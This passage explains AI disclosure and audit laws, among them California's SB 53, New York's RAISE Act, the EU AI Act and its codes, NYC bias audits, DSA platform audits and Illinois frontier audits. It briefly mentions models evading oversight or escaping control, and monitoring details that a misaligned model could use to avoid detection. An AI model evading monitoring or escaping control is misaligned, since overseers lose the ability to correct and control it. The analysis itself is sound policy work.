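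Safety frameworks came later. A card describes one model at one time, whereas a framework sets out how the developer will decide whether any of its models is too dangerous to train or release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework. A typical framework defines thresholds of dangerous capability, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and states what happens if it has.

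Lawmakers then made these existing documents compulsory. New York's legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were giving consistent and sufficient information. California and New York both let a developer meet the duty by putting the required information in a system card or model card. A company that already published thorough cards could keep its format and add whatever was missing. But readers of a long card may be unable to tell which material is compulsory and which is voluntary.

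### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law imposes heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten topics and to comply with it. Several topics concern the assessment of catastrophic risk: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the measures taken when a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, and the review of all this before a release. Others concern the security of unreleased models, responses to safety incidents, and risks from the developer's own use of its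 models, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law does not specify where a threshold should be or which tests to run.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The basic version gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This would reveal almost nothing about safety. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework, but it does not have to publish the assessments themselves.

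A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so outsiders may not learn of the change for a month. The law doesn't define "material modification" for this purpose or require the developer to list what it changed, so an honest justification can still omit some changes. Zhu found that developers' own accounts didn't clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes to their commitments.

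New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Descriptions of the 2025 bill may be out of date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's computing and revenue thresholds, ten topics and 30-day rule. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A biased hiring model could not meet this definition, even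 if it wrongly rejected a very large number of applicants.

Where the two laws differ, New York's is usually stricter. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, listing their addresses, contacts and major owners, and renew it every two years. The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. This power may matter more than the difference in wording, because the office could require more specific content without a new law.

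### The EU's framework and model report

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this is a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate the risks, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how. Its safety and security chapter centres on two documents, a framework for the company and a report for each model.

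The signatory sends its framework, every update to it, and its model report to the European Commission's AI Office. The model report must contain more than the American reports, including an explanation of why the signatory considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would stop holding. An auditor could work with this explanation more easily than with a list of completed tests, because it identifies the assumptions to check. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the signatory also describes how it has used the model, including in developing and evaluating other models.

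The public sees much less of this, because the Code only requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The EU's regulator receives a fuller account than California or New York requires, but large developers in those states must publish their whole framework apart from redactions.

### What the public does not see

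| Document | The public sees | Only the authority sees | The author may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian agency statement | General types of AI use, effects and safeguards | Register of individual uses and their risk ratings | Individual uses |
| UK record | Details of each tool | No separate report required | Anything exempt under freedom of information law |
| California's SB 53 | Framework; report on each model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
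| New York's RAISE Act | Framework; report on each model; list of registered developers | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports; contact details | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and model reports | Commercially sensitive details and those that would weaken safeguards |

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and the public learns little about the risks of that use. In California, large developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. In New York, developers can only request a different schedule, and a state office has to agree to it. New York also exempts these summaries and developers' incident reports from its freedom of information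 law. From 2028, New York will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's equivalent report to its legislature is due from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Developers have good reason to keep some of this confidential, because a precise description of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They also point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. Regulators may therefore receive little more detail than the public does.

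California and New York also leave the first decision about redactions to the developer, which may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law routinely requires it to send the full text to the state. An official would first have to suspect, from the redacted version alone, that a redaction was unjustified.

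The UK government gives officials a more practical test, which is to imagine that someone has requested the complete record under the Freedom of Information Act. They should publish what they would release, and remove what they would withhold or describe it more generally. They should publish nothing only in the rare case where they would refuse to confirm that the tool exists. The government suggests marking a withheld field as exempt and giving the reason, and warns departments against using commercial confidentiality too broadly. It argues that companies that want to sell tools for decisions about the public should accept this level of openness.

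### Training data and notices to affected people

Training data disclosure requirements apply to a wider range of companies. California's AB 2013 has no revenue threshold like the one for large frontier developers. It covers generative AI systems and services released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 and offered to Californians. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the developer had to post documentation about the training data by 1 January 2026, and must do so before each later release or substantial modification.

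The required content is a high-level summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists its main elements: the sources and approximate size of the datasets, how the developer collected and cleaned them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they include synthetic, personal or copyrighted material. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary using a template from the AI Office. If the hiring company built its tool on someone else's general-purpose model, the summary would cover that model's data but not the past applications the company used to teach the tool whom to recommend.

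A summary may also fail to answer a reader's question. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book cannot find out from a summary that lists only "books". Shen and colleagues call the ability to check for a particular item in the data "membership access" and place it at a different level of transparency from documentation. She cannot settle the matter by questioning the model either, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. Other facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, leave no trace in the model.

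Notices are addressed to the people a system affects. Article 13 of the GDPR requires an organisation that collects personal data from someone to tell them at the time what it will use the data for. If it will make a significant decision about them entirely by automated means, it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require an employer to tell applicants if it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

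As with Colorado's notices, a rejected applicant can learn from these that a tool was used in her own case, but they need not include the pass rates for men and women.

### Describing one's own conduct

Most of these duties require an organisation to describe what it does, and few set a standard for its conduct. An Australian agency must outline its safeguards, and a British department must list a tool's risks and the measures against them. Neither publication rule specifies how good the safeguards must be, although other policies and laws may. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk goes further, but under the Code the signatory defines the level of risk it will accept.

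Besides requiring disclosure, California and New York prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they impose civil penalties on large developers that break their own frameworks. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty in that state at up to $1 million per violation. These penalties make promises that used to be voluntary legally enforceable, but they also give developers a reason to promise less.

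Suppose two developers each release six models in a year. One developer's framework commits it to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, so it breaks the law if it tests only five. The other meets its commitment by testing one model, because its framework promises only one such test a year.

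## What counts as an audit report or a certificate?

The developer that promised to test every model and then tested five out of six has broken the law, but outsiders may never learn of it. An auditor could find out if the audit covers the promise and the auditor can see the test records. Laws and standards use the word "audit" for checks that differ in what they cover and which records the auditor can see. New York City requires the calculation of some simple ratios, while the EU requires a yearly review of a platform's compliance with a whole chapter of legislation. Certifiers audit how an organisation manages AI, and Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028.

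| Audit | Who needs one | What the auditor examines | Criteria | Result | The public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that rely on automated hiring tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | No pass mark | Impact ratios | Summary with the ratios |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms | Compliance with the Act's due diligence duties and with voluntary codes | The Act, applied through the platform's own benchmarks | Positive, positive with comments, or negative | Audit report and the platform's response |
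| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Any organisation that wants a certificate | How the organisation manages AI | The standard | Certificate or none | Certificate |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with framework and disclosure duties | The law and the developer's own framework | Account of compliance and deviations | Summary and redacted report |

### New York City's bias audit

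New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), speaking as head of the department that enforces the law, said the bias audit was "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept" when the law passed. The department published two draft definitions before adopting a final one in April 2023, and it began enforcing the law that July.

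The definition, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), centres on a figure called the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If an employer using the tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is:

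0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares these shares in the same way. This measure is crude for an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants, because women and men could be equally likely to score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00, while nearly all the very high scores go to men.

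The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The department's worked example shows why the combinations are useful. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979, but Native American and Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, the lowest of any combination. However, there are only 17 women in that group, and the employer selected seven of them. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does. The published summary must still justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

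Age and disability are not among the required categories, so an auditor would not have to check the hiring company's prediction that older applicants may score badly. The ratio also counts all applicants, whether or not they could do the job, so it would not show the hiring tool's lower pass rate for capable women.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. The employer must also post the date it started using the tool, and keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool for a decision.

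An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.20, and go on using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, because the law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. The calculation is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, but the city did not adopt the four-fifths threshold those guidelines are known for. In assurance terms, the auditor measures the ratio but has no criterion to judge it by. Laws against discrimination still apply, and a very low published ratio might help a rejected applicant who wants to sue.

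Many tools fall outside the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight doesn't need an audit.

The employer must ensure that an audit takes place, but the tool's vendor can commission one and share the results with its customers. The auditor must be capable of impartial judgment, must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. The state comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

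### What pooled data can hide

The audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. A small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio, and a new customer has no records. The rule therefore lets the auditor combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. This gives a better estimate of the tool's average effect, but that average can differ from the tool's effect at every employer in the pool.

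Suppose employers A and B both use the hiring tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50, for women |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50, for men |
| Pooled | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00, no difference |

Women are half as likely as men to be selected at employer A, and the reverse is true at employer B, but the pooled figures show equal selection rates. A single tool could easily produce this pattern if A hires warehouse staff and B hires carers. The department doesn't require employers in a pool to have used the tool for similar jobs.

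Employers A and B could both publish the ratio of 1.00. The rule lets an employer that has already used the tool rely on pooled data if it gave its own records to the auditor. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' data without contributing any. In one of the department's examples, even an employer with three years of statistically significant records may choose between an audit of those records and a pooled audit. The rule doesn't prevent that employer from calculating both ratios first and publishing the better one.

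Pooling can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose employer C has 300 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each, while employer D has 100 male and 300 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Both have a ratio of 1.00. Together they select 160 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women, which gives a ratio of 0.50, because most of the women applied to employer D, which rejects 90% of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A breakdown by employer would prevent both errors, but the rule does not require one, although the summary has to explain where the data came from.

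An employer can also limit the records to one region or period, although the audit should explain why. If the auditor decides that there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the employer can use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of how it was produced. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex from other information, so they leave people who did not state it out of the ratios and count them separately. In the department's main example, this excludes 250 of 2,821 people, or nearly 9 percent.

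### Audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The audit covers all the platform's duties under the Act's due diligence chapter, including those on risk assessment, content moderation, advertising and recommender systems. It also covers the platform's commitments under voluntary codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Nineteen companies published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

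The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the rules of procedure. The period covered by each audit must start where the previous one ended. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance. Before the work begins, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls, its past measurements, the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms. It must also provide access to the necessary data, staff, premises and testing environments.

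For each duty, the auditor then estimates how likely a wrong conclusion is, by considering three risks:

- inherent risk, that a service of this kind will break the rule in the first place
- control risk, that the platform's own checks will miss a false or incomplete statement
- detection risk, that the auditor will miss it as well

For example, a video platform popular with children has a high inherent risk of breaching its duty to protect minors, so the auditor should do more work on that duty than on the duty to publish a contact address.

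The auditor must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse whether the platform complies with each duty. Tests of the algorithms themselves are compulsory only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The regulation's preamble recommends tests for algorithmic systems generally, such as experiments in a simulated environment or independent attempts to reproduce the platform's accuracy figures. But the binding articles would allow an auditor who had no doubts to reach a conclusion about a recommender system from logs, documents and interviews.

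Auditors must also evaluate the platform's yearly risk assessment. They examine how the platform identified each risk, whether it rated probability and severity appropriately, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. They then compare the risks before and after the platform's countermeasures and judge whether those measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a kind of judgment that New York City's auditors never have to make.

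The criteria for these judgments come partly from the platform, because the auditor must base them on the benchmarks that the platform supplied. Suppose a duty requires the platform to handle users' complaints in a timely manner, and the platform's benchmark is an answer within 30 days. The auditor finds that the platform met the benchmark but thinks 30 days is too slow. Under the preamble, an auditor who finds a platform compliant by its own benchmarks but has remarks on them should conclude "positive with comments", so the platform still passes.

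This arrangement makes some sense because the Act uses words such as "timely" and "proportionate" without numbers, and if each auditor invented their own, nobody could compare the reports. The platform's figures at least give the auditor something definite to check, and the auditor can point out a weak benchmark in the remarks. But two platforms can receive the same conclusion for very different conduct, so a reader needs to know the benchmark as well as the conclusion.

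### How one failure changes the overall opinion

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. It is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks or suggests minor improvements, and "negative" if it did not comply. The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion on the platform's legal duties, and gives a separate opinion on each voluntary code or protocol. The overall opinion follows a fixed rule:

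- If every conclusion is positive, the opinion is positive.
- If at least one is positive with comments and none is negative, the opinion is positive with comments.
- If at least one is negative, the opinion is negative.

Under the EU's rule, an auditor who finds that a platform broke one of its 40 duties must give the same negative opinion as if it had broken all 40. ISAE 3000 would allow the auditor to accept the platform's claim "except for" the one failure, if the failure's effects were not pervasive. The EU's rule stops a platform from using a long list of easy duties to outweigh a serious breach. But readers cannot tell from the overall opinion whether a platform is nearly compliant or reckless, so they have to read the individual conclusions.

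If the auditor cannot get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, they must explain the circumstances and the reasons in the report, much as in a disclaimer under ISAE 3000. The rule for combining conclusions doesn't expressly cover this situation. Read literally, it would allow an overall opinion of "positive with comments" when the auditor had comments on one duty, no conclusion on another and no negative findings. The auditor could also explain that no overall opinion was possible.

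A platform that receives anything other than a positive report must respond to the auditor's recommendations. Under Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, it has one month after receiving them to adopt an "audit implementation report" describing what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to correct a breach. The social network X (2025) produced an implementation report in September 2025 in response to an audit report dated 1 September.

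The platform writes this response itself, but the next year's auditor must check whether the platform met its duties relating to the previous audit. If the same firm does both audits, it must explain how it kept its assessment objective. The audit report becomes public three months after the audit is complete, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Certificates for management systems

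A company can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system here means the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation directs its work with AI. IEC (2025), one of the two bodies that issue the standard, describes certification as a third-party assessment open to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems. The hiring company and a supermarket that buys its tool could therefore each get a certificate.

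Neither certificate would show how the tool treats applicants. Suppose the hiring company has a written procedure for testing the tool every quarter. If women's pass rate falls below 80 percent of men's, a named manager must review the figures and record a decision. One quarter, women's pass rate is 60 percent of men's. The manager reviews the figures, decides to leave the tool running until the next release and records that decision. A certifier could find that everyone had followed the procedure, even though the tool was passing women at a much lower rate than men.

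A good management system makes this outcome less likely. A company with no procedure might never have noticed the fall, and a competent certifier might object to a procedure that lets a manager do nothing about it. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has someone whose job is to look at such figures. An employer that wants the figures themselves needs a test of the tool.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. Separate certification bodies audit companies, and accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is for both. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.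 BSI, the British standards body, gives the newness of this certification market as another reason in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

ISO (2025) sets requirements for the certifier's work from beginning to end. The certifier must manage conflicts of interest and employ people with both general and AI-specific technical competence, who must demonstrate their knowledge and experience. It must also determine the scope of the certificate and the length of the audit. A compulsory annex governs audit time, which should make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering a very quick audit. Other requirements cover remote audits, sampling when a company has several sites, and access to the company's documents. After granting a certificate, the certifier carries out follow-up checks called surveillance, recertifies the company, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

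The scope of a certificate matters to anyone who relies on it. The hiring company might have only the office that develops its tool certified and leave out the team that adjusts the tool for each customer, even if those adjustments cause most of the difference between the tool's results for men and women. A reader who sees only a logo on the company's website would not know this. The requirements for certifiers are also harder to look up than those in a law, because ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, the 31-page standard that contains them.

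Product certification is a separate activity, and certifiers have their own standard for it, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO notes that product certification schemes can also use ISO/IEC 42006, so a future certificate for a hiring tool might include an audit of its maker's management system as well as tests of the tool. Conformity assessment of AI products under EU law is another separate activity.

### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

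Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and applies the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California and New York. The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

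The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to section 10, although Skadden describes it as a check of compliance with the law's obligations in general. Section 10 requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Other sections require them to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers. The framework has to describe how the developer responds to incidents, so the auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure, but would not have to check whether the state received a report on time.

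Many of the audit's criteria come from the developer's own framework, because the developer must comply with it. An auditor would probably report a material deviation by the developer that tested only five of its six models, but not by the one that promised a single test a year.

The first audits may also have little to examine, because the duty to publish and follow a framework and the duty to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who starts that month can check whether the framework exists and covers the ten required topics, but will have only a few weeks of evidence on whether the developer follows it.

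The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but cannot make the payment or its amount depend on the results. The law does not require the auditor to have a licence or the state's approval. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law does not specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance.

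The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents it published with redactions. For security reasons, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law refers to "materials" and does not expressly entitle the auditor to run tests on a model.

The auditor's report must cover:

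- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, a phrase the law leaves undefined
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including the powers of the senior staff responsible for them
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed

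The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

Illinois does not require developers to respond to the audit's recommendations, although the EU requires platforms to do so. But a developer that does not follow its own framework, or fails to have an audit, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An audit report that describes a deviation from the framework could therefore help the state's attorney general bring a case.

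Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report on its website. It may first redact the report on the same grounds as in California and New York. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the developer may redact what it provides then too. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterwards. Officials who suspected that a redaction concealed a missed test would need another legal power to see the original.

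## What does each document prove in law, and can one serve several regimes?

An Illinois audit report can help the state bring a case against the developer that paid for it. Many other documents protect their authors, but to very different degrees. From weakest to strongest, a document can satisfy a filing duty, count as evidence that its author took care, give the author a defence or a presumption of compliance, or make it legal to sell a product.

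### From filing to permission to sell

A city council that sends its completed fundamental rights questionnaire to the market surveillance authority has met the filing duty in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, but it has not shown that its hiring tool treats applicants lawfully. Failing to file a document can be a violation in itself, and so can filing one with too little content. California's SB 53, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), for example, penalises a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document".

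California's rules on employment discrimination, which have expressly covered automated tools since October 2025, treat documents as evidence of care. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, is relevant to the claim and to any defence. The court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. A thorough report helps the employer but does not bind the court. If the report showed a low pass rate for women and the employer then changed nothing for a year, it would probably help the applicant.

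Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as one from NIST. Its records of the review and of its compliance with the framework could decide the case. Colorado's original AI law would have presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it completed its impact assessments and met its other duties, but the presumption was dropped with the rest of that law.

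From December 2027, a provider must complete a conformity assessment and sign a declaration before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU. Selling without them will be illegal, however good the system is. No other document has as strong an effect as the declaration, but it does not prove that the system is safe. National authorities can still investigate a system once it is on sale and order the provider to fix or withdraw it, even if it complies with the Act, when it presents a risk.

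### Conformity assessment step by step

The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether" a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The hiring company will have to take five steps:

1. It writes a technical file, which describes the tool, its training data, its risk management and its performance, and includes test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed.
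2. It assesses the tool against the Act's requirements. Some providers do this themselves, which the Act calls internal control, and others need a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity, in which it identifies the tool, states that the tool meets the requirements and accepts sole responsibility for that statement.
4. It adds the CE marking, the two letters that also appear on toys and electrical goods in the EU. Software can carry the marking in digital form.
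5. It registers itself and the tool in an EU database, with a copy of the declaration.

The company cannot choose who does the assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, set out which procedure applies to each kind of high-risk system:

- For critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice, the provider must use internal control.
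- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider may use internal control only if it fully applies officially recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the provider follows the procedure in the law on that product and includes the AI Act's requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 43* states that the Digital Omnibus has since amended the article containing these rules. However, the changes to conformity assessment described in *Digital Omnibus on AI* concern how notified bodies gain approval, not which systems need a notified body.

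According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, internal control requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine the technical file to judge whether the tool also meets them, and verify that the tool's design and development process matches the file. The annex does not require different people to write and check the file. A notified body, by contrast, must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgment.

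The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on the grounds that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety, and presents it as suitable for an initial phase. This is reasonable, since an incompetent outside check could give employers false confidence. But under this arrangement, a tool that screens millions of job applicants will need no outside check, while AI in a medical device may need one.

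Jacobs and colleagues also argue that the classification of AI in products does not adequately consider risks specific to AI, because such AI counts as high-risk only if the law on the product already requires an outside assessment. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees outside assessors and so has some interest in the question, but readers can check their argument against the legal texts.

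The hiring company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. Changes that the company foresaw or planned in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A company that describes its quarterly retraining in the technical file may therefore be able to keep changing the model, within the limits it described, under the old declaration.

A provider that decides its listed system is not high-risk can skip the assessment, the declaration and the marking, but not the registration. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in 2025. Lawmakers refused, according to the law firm Cooley, although the procedure for these systems is simpler. Regulators will still have a list of the providers that have exempted themselves.

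### Presumption of conformity

A provider can defend its technical file more easily if it followed a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. The provider no longer has to argue that its method was good enough.

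The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported that drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public consultation. Danish Standards expected consultations on the bias and data quality drafts in September.

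The hiring company can therefore follow a recognised standard for its procedures, but not yet for measuring whether the tool treats women and men equally. If the bias standard is not ready by December 2027, the company will still certify itself, but will have to describe its own solution in the technical file. By contrast, a maker of facial recognition software with no standard to follow would normally have to go to a notified body, an outside assessor. It would also need one for part of its assessment if the EU had recognised a standard only with a restriction, according to *Article 43 Conformity assessment*.

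The presumption also gives the people who write standards considerable influence, because many companies will work from the standard rather than the Act. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

Following a code of practice has a weaker effect. Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory could keep every commitment and still break the law, for example by accepting a level of risk the Commission considers too high. A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, points out that a newer code on labelling AI-generated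 content has the same limit.

### When a document counts against its author

In its January assessment, the hiring company predicted that older applicants might score badly. If an older applicant later sues, her lawyer can use the assessment to show that the company knew about the risk. A company that had never considered the question would have no such record, although in California the lack of testing could also count against it.

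A false statement can itself be a violation. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements about whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If the developer that tested only five of its six models knowingly reports that it tested all six, it violates this ban as well as its framework.

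California's lawmakers weakened this ban before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the maximum per violation fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent.

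SB 53 does not cover claims about bias in hiring tools, but laws against deceptive marketing can. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC's settlement bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing. "Our hiring tool does not discriminate" is a similar claim. In the EU, a provider that answers an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover.

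These liabilities discourage lying, but they also discourage precision. Suppose the hiring company is choosing between two sentences for its website:

- "We test the tool every quarter and withdraw it if women's pass rate falls below 80 percent of men's."
- "We regularly review our tool for fairness."

If a company says it runs quarterly tests, missing one quarter makes that statement false. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer claim that it conducts regular reviews, which would remain true almost regardless of what the company did. SB 53's good-faith exemption makes honest mistakes less risky for frontier developers, but it gives them no reason to volunteer a number.

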